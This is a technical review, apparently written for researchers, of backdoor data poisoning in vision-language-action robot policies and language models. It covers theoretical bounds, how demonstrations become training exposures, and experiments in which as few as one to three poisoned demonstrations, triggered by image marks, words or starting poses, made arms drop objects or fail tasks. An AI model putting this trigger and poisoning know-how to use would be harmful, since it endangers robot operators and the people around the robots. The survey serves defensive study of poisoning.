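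### Patterns that a small model never learns

In some experiments with language models, material that made up too small a share of the training data had almost no effect even after thousands of repeats. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 synthetic biographies with ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall each person's birthday, employer and similar details. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% of training or less, but its recall improved quickly above 30%. At 20%, recall was still near zero even after the researchers extended training to 512 billion tokens, by which point each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

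They also measured how much training it took to reach a given level of recall. If only the number of exposures mattered, halving the share would double the training time, and that was roughly true while the biographies made up more than 40% of the mixture. Below that, the time grew exponentially with the inverse of the share, or even faster, so the share mattered rather than the number of exposures, even though the model and facts were the same.

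Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model with limited capacity does best to use it where it reduces the average loss most, and learning material that makes up a small share of training reduces that loss very little. Larger models have capacity to spare, so the critical share falls as a power of model size. A single backdoor should take much less capacity to store than 320,000 biographies, which is probably why far smaller shares of poison work. But Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for one narrow skill, calculating the slope between two points, so even a simple rule may have one.

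Earlier work on simpler models also links capacity to backdoors. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) identifies training settings that leave a model flexible enough to learn its ordinary task but not the backdoor, so it stays accurate on clean inputs and the trigger has little effect. A compact robot policy trained on a very broad mixture could in principle be in this position. A few planted demonstrations might then be less of a concern, but the policy would probably also fail to learn rare legitimate tasks.

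### A solvable theory of general degradation

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) calculates how much poisoning degrades a language model's ordinary performance. The theory doesn't cover whether a triggered backdoor succeeds. It is relevant to backdoors only because a poisoned model should still perform normally without the trigger.

They trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text with controlled shares of poison. Each poisoned sequence contained a fixed trigger, followed by random characters in one set of runs and French text in another. The outcome they analysed was perplexity on clean text, compared with a clean model of the same size and training length. The relative increase, Δ, approximately followed

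Δ ≈ C·α^m

where α is the poisoning rate. The exponent m was generally not a whole number, and it drifted with model size and training time.

A fractional exponent is surprising because a smooth loss should give an exponent of exactly 2. Mixing in a small share α of poisoned data shifts the best parameters by an amount proportional to α. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of that shift, and the damage is proportional to α². Halder and colleagues prove this for any loss that is smooth enough around a well-defined minimum, so at least one of those conditions must fail in practice when the exponent is fractional.

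Their candidate is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information, combined with a cutoff τ that limits the influence of any one example. Lowering the cutoff reduces the harm poison can do but discards useful information from the extremes. They solve this trade-off exactly in a regression problem with P unknown parameters and D samples, where each sample informs only one parameter. The probability that a clean example is more extreme than t falls as t^(−q), so a smaller q means heavier tails.

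The answer depends on how much data there is for each parameter. When P and D grow together, each parameter has only a handful of clean samples, and one poisoned sample can overwhelm them. Poison is rare but severe where it lands, and the damage is

Kτ^(−q) + Bατ²

where K and B are constants. Choosing the best cutoff leaves damage proportional to α^(q/(q+2)). When data is ample, every parameter has many clean samples and a small, diluted dose of poison, and the best achievable damage is proportional to α^(2−2/q). For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of 100 would reduce the damage only tenfold in the first case but a hundredfold in the second. Simulations of the regression problem matched the predicted exponents for q between 1.5 and 4. For very heavy tails, with q below about 1.24, the order reverses and ample data gives the smaller exponent.

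The connection to real language models is looser. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like the cutoff, because training moves the parameters quickly along some directions and barely along others. They predict that m starts near 1, then falls towards 0 in smaller models and rises above 1 in larger ones. This prediction relies on assumptions about the curvature of the loss, and their numerical evidence for those assumptions comes from one model with 168 million parameters.

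Every quantity in the theory depends on the poisoning rate, so the theory supports the share of poisoned samples as the right measure of general damage. It gives no reason to expect that the share is also the right measure for a rare trigger. The theory's two regimes could still matter for robot mixtures. A task with thousands of clean demonstrations resembles a parameter with ample data, while a task with only three resembles a parameter that a single bad sample can overwhelm, even if the whole mixture contains a million recordings.

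### Bounds for triggered backdoors

Theorists have also asked directly how many poisoned samples a backdoor needs, and their results differ mainly in what they assume about the overlap between the trigger and clean data. According to *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), the number that is enough for a classifier grows with

(V + log(1/δ)) / e

where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is, δ is the chance that the attack fails and e is the error that the attacker will tolerate on triggered inputs. The amount of clean data doesn't appear. This is the near-constant answer in the form of a theorem, as long as the model can memorise odd cases without disturbing its ordinary predictions. If it has no such capacity, no backdoor is possible.

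The constant may be very large, though. For a linear classifier with d inputs, V is d + 1, and for a large neural network the bound would be far above the numbers of poisoned samples that work in experiments. The bound shows that the number needed doesn't have to grow with the clean data, but it doesn't help predict how many poisoned demonstrations would compromise a VLA.

The analysis by Wang and colleagues suggests that the share matters. Their upper bound on the error for triggered inputs includes the model's overall error divided by the poisoning rate. With k poisoned examples in a dataset of N, that term is N/k times the overall error. If the attacker holds k fixed and the overall error shrinks more slowly than 1/N as the dataset grows, the bound gets looser. A loose upper bound doesn't prove that the attack fails, and they leave open what happens as the poisoned share shrinks towards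 zero. They conjecture that it depends on the clean data and the learning algorithm. For example, if a learner copies the majority of the ten nearest training examples, six poisoned examples close to the triggered input control its answer, however many clean ones lie further away.

Wang and colleagues also show that triggers work best in directions where clean data varies least. Where clean data doesn't vary at all, even a tiny trigger can succeed, as long as the poisoned share doesn't shrink toward zero. A fixed camera over a bare table produces many such directions, because parts of the image never change. Pooling recordings from many rooms, cameras and tables adds variation in those directions. A more diverse mixture might therefore protect a policy better than a larger set of recordings of the same scene, even if the exact trigger object never appears in clean data.

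The same assumption about overlap explains how one poisoned sample can be enough. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove this for an attacker who knows the size of the dataset, the training method and limits on the size of the inputs, but not the individual examples. For linear classification, the magnitude of the poisoned sample must exceed approximately NτR, where R is the largest magnitude of a clean input and τ here is a bound on the overlap between the clean examples and the poisoned direction. One sample is still enough for a larger dataset, but its magnitude must grow in proportion to the dataset's size. This requirement stops depending on N only if the overlap is zero, just as N drops out of the competition model when c is zero.

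Poisoned samples in robot data can't have arbitrarily large values, because pixel values have a fixed range and developers usually rescale actions to a standard range. Peinemann and colleagues report that on real datasets the attack worked with samples of much smaller magnitude than the worst-case bound requires. They did not study whether a defender could detect these samples.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses how strong a trigger must be for a given poisoned fraction, using a single artificial neuron that separates two overlapping clouds of data points. If the model can only reweight fixed features, the required strength scales with the inverse square root of the fraction. If it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the required strength scales with only the inverse fourth root. In tests based on MNIST digits, with 1% of one class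 poisoned and the same trigger strength, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. In both cases, ordinary accuracy changed only with the square of the poisoned fraction, so accuracy tests would reveal little.

Seddik and Seddik's formula doesn't imply a near-constant count, although they present their result as a theoretical counterpart to the one seen in language models. If an attacker keeps the count fixed while the clean data grows a hundredfold, the poisoned fraction falls a hundredfold and the trigger must be about 3.2 times as strong. At a fixed trigger strength, the attacker needs a fixed fraction. This follows from the overlapping clouds, in which clean points always vary a little along the trigger's direction. A physical object of a given size has an approximately fixed strength as a trigger when seen by a robot's camera. If ordinary scenes overlap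 with it in this way, feature learning makes the attack easier but does not make the required count constant.

These bounds concern ordinary training, whereas the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on the best possible defence. Under the conjecture, if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to make a correct prediction, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned samples in a dataset of N, up to a constant factor. This limit grows with the dataset, but ordinary training may fail with far fewer poisoned samples. The conjecture covers attacks on one known test case. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) cautions that applying it to attacks on overall accuracy may overstate their power, because the same poison would have to damage many cases.

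For a robot policy, n, the number of randomly drawn demonstrations a learner needs to master a task, varies greatly between tasks. If a learner could master a common task from 50 demonstrations, the limit in a mixture of a million would be around 20,000 poisoned ones. If a task makes up only one in 20,000 demonstrations, a learner has to draw about 20,000 to see it once, and the limit drops to around 50, which is also the number of clean demonstrations of that task in the mixture.

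## How one demonstration becomes many training updates

The theory and the language-model experiments both count training samples. In language-model pretraining, a poisoned document is usually a single sample that the model processes once. In robot training, software cuts each demonstration into a hundred or more samples, shuffles them among those from other demonstrations, and often goes through the whole collection many times. Comparing 250 poisoned documents with three poisoned demonstrations is therefore misleading unless both are converted to a common unit.

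### Windows and action chunks

A policy that predicts action chunks needs training examples that contain several actions in a row. Xu and colleagues cut each demonstration into overlapping windows of eight timesteps and treat every window as a separate example. Their 432 demonstrations contain 52,970 frames, one per timestep, so an average demonstration has about 123 frames and yields about 116 complete windows.

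Because the windows overlap, each action appears in up to eight of them, and longer chunks overlap more. In the experiments of *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), SmolVLA, a small policy, predicts 50 actions at a time. A single altered action could therefore appear in up to 50 windows, usually alongside many unaltered actions.

Souly and colleagues trained language models that learned from all the tokens of a poisoned document in the same update. To treat a document the way robot training treats a demonstration, a developer would have to cut it into overlapping passages, scatter them across the training run and reuse each one several times.

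### Counting exposures

An exposure is one occasion on which a poisoned window enters a gradient update. The expected number over a training run is

E = S × B × w × f

where S is the number of updates, B the number of windows in each update, w the sampling weight of the attacker's dataset, and f the poisoned fraction of that dataset's frames. S × B is the total number of windows that the policy processes, and w × f is the effective share of poison among them. If there is only one dataset, w is 1.

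Xu and colleagues trained for 15,000 updates with two windows per GPU, the processor that does the training. Each GPU therefore processed 30,000 windows, or about 69 for each of the 432 demonstrations. Since only about half of the timesteps in a poisoned demonstration were altered, roughly 35 of the 69 windows would carry the trigger:

15,000 × 2 × 1 × (1/432 × 1/2) ≈ 35

The number of windows each demonstration supplies depends on the number of GPUs. RLinf's *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, a copy of the code for the fine-tuning recipe that Xu and colleagues followed, recommends between one and eight. With eight, an average demonstration would supply about 556 windows, and a poisoned one would supply about 278 with the trigger. But each update averages over all its windows, so a poisoned window would make up a sixteenth of an update, compared with half on one GPU. The backdoor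 may not become much stronger, because there would be eight times as many exposures but each would have an eighth of the weight.

This short training run would amount to less than one epoch, or pass through the dataset, on one GPU and about 4.5 epochs on eight. *PrimitiveVLA* (2026) uses the same recipe for 150,000 iterations on eight GPUs. Each GPU processes two windows per batch and adds up the gradients from four batches before updating, for a total of 64 windows per update. If an iteration means an update, then with these settings the policy would process about 22,000 windows from each of Xu and colleagues' demonstrations, over 300 times the one-GPU figure.

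Batch sizes can also differ between policies within a single study. In *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), π0.5 trains on 256 windows per update and OpenVLA-OFT trains on 64. Two policies with the same poisoning rate may therefore have very different numbers of exposures to poisoned data.

### Repetition in a large pretraining run

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes pretraining on 970,000 demonstrations for 27 epochs, with 2,048 windows per update. Language and vision-language models typically go through their data only once or twice, but *OpenVLA* reports that performance on real robots kept improving with more passes until the policy correctly predicted over 95% of the action tokens in its training data.

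According to the code repository of OpenVLA (2024), the released checkpoint comes from update 295,000. At 2,048 windows per update, that is about 604 million windows, or an average of 623 per demonstration. If the trigger were present throughout an average poisoned demonstration, the policy would be exposed to it 623 times, compared with once for a document in language-model pretraining.

The checkpoint's file name gives the epoch as 40 instead of 27. Epochs are ambiguous in a weighted mixture because training goes through some datasets faster than others. Updates multiplied by batch size is a clearer measure, but the average number of windows per demonstration still differs widely between datasets. BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 demonstrations, had a sampling weight of 13.3%, so each of its demonstrations supplied about 1,340 windows, more than twice the average for the mixture.

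| Training run | Updates | Windows per update | Demonstrations | Windows per average demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, if on one GPU | 15,000 | 2 | 432 | 69 |
| Xu and colleagues, if on eight GPUs | 15,000 | 16 | 432 | 556 |
| The same data with the settings of *PrimitiveVLA* | 150,000 | 64 | 432 | 22,222 |
| *OpenVLA* pretraining | 295,000 | 2,048 | 970,000 | 623 |

So much repetition can make a policy memorise its demonstrations. The OpenVLA repository warns that anyone who fine-tunes the model on BridgeData V2 without altering the images will see nearly 100% action accuracy, because the model has already trained on that data. A policy this accurate has probably learned most planted actions too, although its remaining errors could include a few poisoned demonstrations.

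Repetition doesn't guarantee learning, though. DROID, another large robot dataset, had a weight of 10% in the OpenVLA mixture, but the policy's accuracy on it stayed low throughout training, and the team removed it for the final third. The policy would have trained on a poisoned DROID demonstration only in the first two thirds, and could have forgotten it over the roughly 98,000 updates that followed.

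Later work suggests that some of the repetition is unnecessary. *Open-Source Multimodal Moxin Models with Moxin-VLM and Moxin-VLA* (2025) reports results after 50,000 updates because continuing to 150,000 barely helped. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025), some policies performed almost as well after 100,000 updates as after 200,000. *InstructVLA* (2025) used eight epochs for its main results, but a smaller run with four had a higher average success rate, 61.5% against 56.2%. Stopping earlier would reduce the number of exposures proportionally, with little loss in ordinary performance. These studies didn't test whether it would also prevent a backdoor.

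### Why training length matters when a dataset grows

Suppose a backdoor needs 278 exposures, the number that one poisoned demonstration would supply in the eight-GPU version of Xu and colleagues' run. If the dataset grows a hundredfold, to 43,200 demonstrations, and the developer still trains for 15,000 updates, each poisoned demonstration supplies only about three exposures. The attacker then needs a hundred poisoned demonstrations, which is the same fraction of the dataset as before. If the developer instead trains a hundred times longer, so that the number of epochs stays the same, one poisoned demonstration is enough again.

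A policy could therefore need a constant number of exposures and still appear to need a fixed fraction of poisoned demonstrations. Language-model pretraining mostly avoids this problem because training on more text normally takes more updates, and each document still appears about once. A robot experiment that adds clean data has to report whether training also became longer, or its result will be hard to interpret.

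### Near-identical frames

Hundreds of exposures from one demonstration are worth less than the same number from different demonstrations, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the difference. If n observations all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

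independent observations. For 123 windows, this is about 9 when ρ is 0.1 and about 2 when ρ is 0.5. Real windows don't all have the same correlation. Frames from a slow reach may be nearly interchangeable, while the moments before and after a grasp differ a lot. More epochs add exposures but no new scenes.

In an extreme example from Bühler and Schutera, each poisoned demonstration repeats one still observation for its full length, always with the same target position for the arm. They fine-tuned for 40,000 updates on 320 clean demonstrations and up to three poisoned ones. Even with one window per update, three poisoned demonstrations would have supplied about 370 exposures, and a larger batch proportionally more, but all of them came from three still observations. The trigger nevertheless stopped the robot from completing its task, so a backdoor that only has to freeze the arm seems to need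 very little variety in its poisoned data.

Variety matters more when the trigger can look different in deployment. Xu and colleagues trained one backdoor with a coloured mark always in the same corner of the image, and the backdoor almost never worked when they moved the mark to the centre. More exposures to the mark in that corner probably wouldn't have helped.

### Several poisoned windows in one update

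Poisoned windows can also land in the same batch and share an update. With random shuffling, the expected number of updates that contain at least one is

U = S × (1 − (1 − w·f)^B)

When poison is rare, U is almost equal to E. In OpenVLA's pretraining run, the 623 exposures from one average demonstration would fall in about 622 different updates. With 250 poisoned demonstrations, about 156,000 exposures would fall in 121,000 updates. With 1,000, 623,000 exposures would fall in only about 259,000 updates, and the number of updates containing poison can never exceed 295,000. If the attack's success depends on the number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data, as Souly and colleagues hypothesise, additional exposures help the attacker less as more batches already contain poison.

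Imperfect shuffling can have the same effect with much less poison. OpenVLA's training code shuffles samples in a buffer of limited size on each GPU. If the buffer is small compared with the dataset, windows from the same demonstration may stay close together and end up in the same batch.

### Episode length, sampling and image changes

The formula for exposures uses the poisoned fraction of frames because many training pipelines draw windows at random from all the frames in a dataset, so longer demonstrations supply more exposures. The LeRobot community collection that Bühler and Schutera describe averages about 463 frames per demonstration, nearly four times as many as Xu and colleagues' data. In a dataset of 500 demonstrations, five poisoned ones, each five times as long as a clean one, would make up 1% of the demonstrations but 4.8% of the frames.

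Some pipelines might instead choose a demonstration first and then a window within it. A demonstration's length would then not affect how often it is sampled, and the five poisoned demonstrations would supply 1% of the windows. The usual poisoning rate counts whole demonstrations, so it accurately predicts exposures only with this kind of sampling or when all the demonstrations are equally long.

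Image augmentation randomly alters images during training, for example by cropping them or changing their colours. It doesn't change how often training draws a poisoned window, but it makes repeated exposures differ, which could help the policy recognise the trigger in new conditions. Augmentation could also weaken the attack, since a random crop may remove a mark near the edge of the image. Xu and colleagues turned augmentation off, and OpenVLA's pretraining didn't use it, so in both cases the policy received the same images on every pass.

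### The closest equivalent to a poisoned document

The best unit for comparing robot policies with language models is the number of updates that contain at least one poisoned window. In pretraining, Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents produced about 250 such updates. Their Llama fine-tuning lasted one epoch, so each poisoned example was also used only once. In Xu and colleagues' run, one poisoned demonstration would appear in about 35 updates on one GPU or 275 on eight. Bühler and Schutera's three poisoned demonstrations appeared in at least about 370. Their result therefore doesn't show that a robot policy is easier to poison than a language model, even though three is far fewer than 250.

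A training window is still only a rough match for a poisoned document. A window with eight actions of seven numbers each gives the policy 56 values to predict, while an average poisoned document gives a language model 1,680 tokens. Learning rates also differ, as does the weight of one example within its batch. Studies would be easier to compare if they also reported the batch size and learning rate.

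The number of distinct poisoned demonstrations still matters because it determines how much work the attacker has to do, which extra epochs don't increase, and limits how many scenes, tasks and robots the poison can cover. In most of these training runs, one demonstration supplies hundreds of exposures or more, so an attacker who needs additional demonstrations probably needs them for variety rather than repetition.

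## The smallest numbers that have worked in robot experiments

Two robot studies tested as few as one or two poisoned demonstrations, and both found an effect. One used a real arm and a trigger word, while the other used a simulated arm and compared trigger words with marks in the image. Their results for trigger words differed, partly because they defined success differently.

### One and three demonstrations on a real arm

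Bühler and Schutera ran SmolVLA on the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. The robot had 30 seconds to pick up a Lego brick from a random position and put it on a black square. They trained one model for 100,000 steps on 320 clean demonstrations. They then trained three copies of it for another 40,000 steps on the same 320 demonstrations plus zero, one or three poisoned ones. Each poisoned demonstration paired an unusual word in the instruction with one fixed pose of the arm.

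Each version then attempted the task 30 times with ordinary instructions and 90 times with the trigger word at the beginning, middle or end. All three succeeded about half the time with ordinary instructions. With the trigger word, the success rate was 6.7% after one poisoned demonstration and 0% after three.

However, the version trained without poison also did worse when the word appeared, succeeding in only 27.8% of trials, apparently because an unfamiliar word was enough to confuse it. The result for one poisoned demonstration should therefore be compared with 27.8%, not 50%, which makes it a drop from 25 successes to 6 in 90 trials. By the corrected measure that *BadVLA* uses, the attack would score about 76% with one poisoned demonstration and 100% with three.

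A drop from 25 to 6 is too large to explain by chance in the trials. But Bühler and Schutera trained only one model for each poison count, and all 90 trials test that one model. Another training run on the same data might turn out differently, and more trials with the first model can't rule that out.

One poisoned demonstration also didn't teach the policy the planted behaviour. Bühler and Schutera compared the policy's predicted movements with 80 clean demonstrations held out of training, scoring the smallest error in any condition as 1 and the largest as 0. With one poisoned demonstration, the score was 0.94 whether or not the trigger word was present. The arm still moved roughly the right way but usually failed to finish. The policy already handled the trigger word badly before it was poisoned, and the single demonstration made this worse. With three, the next number they tested, the score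 fell to 0.17 when the trigger was present, because the policy now sent the arm to the planted pose.

The robot trials alone are somewhat weak evidence that ordinary behaviour survived. With only 30 clean trials per model, a fall from 50% to 35% could easily go unnoticed. The prediction error on clean instructions is more reassuring, since it hardly changed between the three models.

### One or two demonstrations in simulation

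Xu and colleagues came closest to searching for the minimum with their gripper-opening attack on OpenVLA, which they fine-tuned on 432 simulated demonstrations. They compared a coloured mark in the image, a word in the instruction, and both together, at poisoning rates of 5%, 1.25% and 0.31%. The lowest rate works out to 1.3 demonstrations, so they must have poisoned one or two.

| Trigger | About 22 poisoned (5%) | 5 or 6 poisoned (1.25%) | 1 or 2 poisoned (0.31%) |
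|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Text | 100% | 66.7% | 31.2% |
| Both | 100% | 99.7% | 98.2% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs with different random seeds. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies kept at least 95% of the clean policy's success rate.

An attack counted as successful only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of the trigger appearing, which happened once the robot had lifted the object above a set height. When Xu and colleagues tested two of the poisoned policies without the image trigger, the gripper opened in time in at most 1% of trials. Their results therefore need much less correction for accidental successes than results that count every failed task as a successful attack.

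The averages for text triggers are misleading because the standard deviation between seeds was 57 percentage points at 1.25% poisoning (five or six demonstrations) and 53 at 0.31% (one or two). Success rates can only range from 0% to 100%, so three runs can vary that much only if the backdoor nearly always works or nearly always fails in each. With five or six poisoned demonstrations, it must have worked in two runs and failed in the third. With one or two, it must have worked in about nine trials out of ten in one run and failed in the other two runs. An attacker who poisons one or two demonstrations would therefore have something like a one-in-three chance of getting a reliable backdoor, although three runs are too few to estimate that chance well. Pallakonda and colleagues found similar differences between seeds near the threshold for their software agents.

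For image triggers, even the smallest number Xu and colleagues tested, a single poisoned demonstration, was enough. The attack success rate was close to 100% in all three runs. The simplicity of the planted behaviour probably helped. The robot already opens its gripper at the end of every normal demonstration, so the policy only had to learn to open it at a different time. This changes only one of the seven numbers in each action.

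### Where the simulated backdoor kept working

The image backdoor also worked on tasks outside its training data. Xu and colleagues took policies fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial and ran them on LIBERO-Goal without further training, counting only the trials in which the robot lifted the object. The image trigger opened the gripper in 96.3% of 134 such trials, while the text trigger did so in 0.7% of 138. This kind of transfer is easier than carrying out a new task, because opening the gripper is the same action in both suites. They give no poisoning rate for this test, but their default was 5%, so it probably used about 22 poisoned demonstrations. The result therefore doesn't show that a backdoor from one or two would transfer.

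Changing the mark's shape, size or opacity made no difference, but moving it did. Moving it from its usual corner to the opposite one lowered the success rate from 99.5% to 85.5%, and moving it to the centre lowered the rate to 0.5%. The policy seems to have learned to respond to something red in one part of the image. To make the trigger work anywhere, an attacker would presumably need demonstrations with the mark in several places. Even a very small minimum number of poisoned demonstrations could therefore grow with the range of conditions the backdoor has to handle.

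This may explain a much weaker result on a real Franka arm. Xu and colleagues poisoned 4% of the demonstrations for π0-FAST, a version of π0, with a small blue cube as the trigger. The attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials. The cube stayed where it had been during training, but the view changed as the robot moved, so the cube appeared in different parts of the image. But the policy, tasks and trigger also differed from those in the simulation, so the change in view might not be the main cause. Without the size of the dataset, the 4% can't be converted into a count.

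### Why words worked in one study and not the other

Three poisoned demonstrations were enough for a trigger word on the real arm, while five or six were unreliable in simulation. The measure of success explains part of this difference. Bühler and Schutera counted any failure to place the brick as a successful attack, and their unpoisoned policy already failed in 72% of trials with the trigger word. That failure rate accounts for much of the apparent success of one poisoned demonstration, but it doesn't explain why the arm went to the planted pose after three.

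Luck may explain some of the rest. Bühler and Schutera had one training run with three poisoned demonstrations, and it worked. Xu and colleagues had three runs with five or six, and two worked. These results are compatible. If a text backdoor with a handful of demonstrations either takes hold or doesn't, a single run would succeed fairly often.

The poisoned demonstrations in the real-arm study were also easier to learn from. They paired the trigger word with the same pose at every timestep, so the word alone was enough to predict the action. In Xu and colleagues' algorithm, the word is in the instruction for the whole demonstration, but the altered actions begin only after the robot has gripped the object. The policy therefore trains on many timesteps where the word is present and the action is normal, and it has to learn that the word matters only after the grip. The image mark avoids this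 problem because it appears when the actions change.

The choice of word could also matter. Bühler and Schutera used a word that looks invented, while Xu and colleagues used an everyday adverb that might appear in a real instruction. Xu and colleagues also tried a rarer token, which worked in 99.7% of trials. But their figures for the everyday word in that comparison are the same as those for the combined text and image attack at 5%, so the image trigger was probably present too. If so, the comparison is very weak evidence about the choice of word, because in a policy trained with both triggers, removing the word made no difference and removing the image trigger stopped the attack almost completely.

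A third study suggests that policies learn the specific wording of a trigger and, to some extent, its position. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* trained SmolVLA to respond to a tag at the end of the instruction, together with an altered reading of the arm's starting pose. The planted action appeared in 67% of tests with the tag in its usual place, 52% with it in the middle of the instruction and 20% with it at the beginning. Paraphrases never worked. Bühler and Schutera, by contrast, found that the robot failed every time after three poisoned demonstrations, wherever they put the word, but breaking the task took less precise learning than reproducing the planted action. Their policy also followed the planted pose less closely when the word moved. The movement score, where lower is closer, was 0.05 with the word at the front, as in training, and 0.27 with it at the end.

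### Triggers in the arm's starting pose

Guo and colleagues used the arm's starting pose as the trigger, rather than words or images. For each of five tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, they collected 100 demonstrations on a real SO-101 arm. They poisoned ten demonstrations per task, which is their standard rate of 10%. Five policies then failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of triggered trials, depending on the policy and task.

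They also varied the poisoning rate for SmolVLA. At 10%, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and higher rates began to interfere with the robot's normal performance. They chose 10% as the best balance between attack success and normal performance, so ten works well but may not be the smallest number that works.

At the same poisoning rate, SmolVLA failed in 68% to 76% of triggered trials when the poisoned demonstrations contained random movements, and in 89% to 92% when they contained consistent wrong movements. The random movements also hurt its normal performance.

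A starting pose should be a dependable trigger because the robot measures its joint angles directly, whatever the lighting or camera position. In the real-arm comparison, two earlier attacks with visible triggers caused failure in 36% to 76% of trials. In LIBERO-Spatial, where the images are much more uniform, all three attacks scored between 80% and 90%. Visible triggers therefore seem to work less reliably on real robots at least partly because real images vary more.

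These results have the same weakness as the one-demonstration result for SmolVLA, since every failure counts as a successful attack. Guo and colleagues give no figure for unpoisoned policies starting from the trigger pose, which might cause some failures by itself. The problem is clearest in their simulated long tasks, where a poisoned version of ACT, a small policy without a language model, failed 51.7% of ordinary trials and 45.7% of triggered ones. They reported an attack success rate of 45.7%, although the robot failed less often with the trigger than without it.

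### Ordinary objects and conflicting results

Five poisoned demonstrations were enough on two industrial arms. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a FANUC arm and an xArm 6 on sorting and packing tasks. They trained the robots to drop an item while lifting it, using an ordinary workshop object as the trigger. They report that their 10% poisoning rate meant altering five demonstrations, so the dataset must have contained about 50. For each combination of arm and task, the attack worked in eight to ten of ten triggered trials, and the robot completed eight to ten of ten trials without the trigger.

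This is much better than the 20% on the Franka arm, even though the goal in both cases was to drop an object. The trigger objects sat at the edge of an overhead view, where they probably looked much the same throughout a trial. Ten trials per setting leave a lot of uncertainty, but not enough to explain such a large difference.

Plain data poisoning does not work in every study. In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO with a poisoning rate of 5%, or about two demonstrations per task. On LIBERO-Spatial, a simple image patch produced the attacker's behaviour in only 4.5% of triggered trials, and an adapted version of *BadVLA* reached 13.1%. Chen and colleagues argue that clean and poisoned examples pull the model's parameters in opposite directions, and that the clean ones have more influence because there are more of them. Their own method, which tunes the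 poisoned images to reduce this conflict, succeeded more than 80% of the time.

Such a conflict may exist, but it doesn't convincingly explain these failures. If the clean examples had outweighed the poisoned ones, the policies would have done their ordinary tasks well. The policies poisoned with the simpler methods completed only 4.5% to 17.5% of those tasks, so something broader had gone wrong in training. Xu and colleagues used the same base model and task suite, put an image mark in one or two demonstrations, and got a working backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary performance. The planted actions might explain the difference, since changing only the gripper command leaves most of the normal movement intact.

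### Earlier work on simpler policies

Before most of these VLA studies, researchers had poisoned other policies that learn from recorded behaviour. *TrajDeleter* (2024) did so to test a method for removing unwanted training data from agents trained with offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded rewards as well as actions. Altering the actions in 5% of the dataset lowered average performance by 37.0%, 7.0% and 18.8% on three tasks, so the effect of the same poisoning rate can vary greatly between tasks. The attack used no trigger, so these figures measure general damage, not the effect of a backdoor.

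Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, planted a backdoor in a small policy for a simulated racing car. They added a small red patch to some of the images in which the driver was already accelerating and left the actions unchanged. Poisoning 5% of the acceleration images, or 2.31% of the dataset, made the policy accelerate in about 96% of images with the patch, compared with about 31% without a patch. A patch of random noise was less effective, at about 80%. Ordinary driving hardly got worse until the patch was in more than 70% of the acceleration images.

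The racing study's 2.31% is a share of individual images, so it isn't comparable with 2.31% of demonstrations. An attacker could take those images from many drives or from a few. Kalra and colleagues also found that even when a backdoor works almost every time, the harm depends on when the trigger appears. With the patch in 100 randomly chosen images, the average score fell only from 833 to 795. With the patch at moments when the policy was confident about some other action, the score fell to about −4,700.

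### Poisoning rates as counts

The table converts poisoning rates into numbers of demonstrations when the dataset's size is clear. For attacks that aim to make the task fail, the result is the share of triggered trials in which the task failed.

| Study and setting | Rate | Poisoned demonstrations | Result with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera, real arm, word | 0.31% | 1 of 321 | Task fails, 93.3% (72.2% with no poison) |
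| Bühler and Schutera, real arm, word | 0.93% | 3 of 323 | Task fails, 100% |
| Xu and colleagues, simulation, image | 0.31% | 1 or 2 of 432 | Gripper opens, 98.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, simulation, word | 0.31% | 1 or 2 of 432 | Gripper opens, 31.2% |
| Huang and colleagues, simulation, object | 1% | 5 of 500 | Robot completes attacker's task, 86.4% |
| Huang and colleagues, real arm, object | 1% | 2 of 202 per task | Robot completes attacker's task, 57.5% |
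| Chen and colleagues, simulation, tuned image | 5% | About 25 of 500 | Attacker's behaviour, over 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues, real arms, object | 10% | 5 of about 50 | Robot drops item, 80–100% |
| Guo and colleagues, real arm, starting pose | 10% | 10 of 100 per task | Task fails, 89.5–98.3% |
| *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, simulated data, combined triggers | 20% | 100 of 500 | First action matches attacker's, 24–55% |

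The poisoning rates range from 0.31% to 20%, but the 10% and 20% figures are mostly conventions. Zhang and colleagues chose 10% without looking for a lower rate that worked. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* also used 20% as a default, although it tested rates from 10% to 30%. So the 10% and 20% figures are upper limits on what the attacks need.

A high count can also reflect a difficult attack. The 100 poisoned demonstrations in the last row had to teach OpenVLA to respond only to particular combinations of triggers, and some showed normal behaviour so that the policy would learn when not to respond. This attack succeeded less often than the one that taught OpenVLA to open a gripper with one or two demonstrations. The figures from Huang and colleagues need caution for a different reason, because their attacker tunes the trigger and controls the training as well as poisoning demonstrations.

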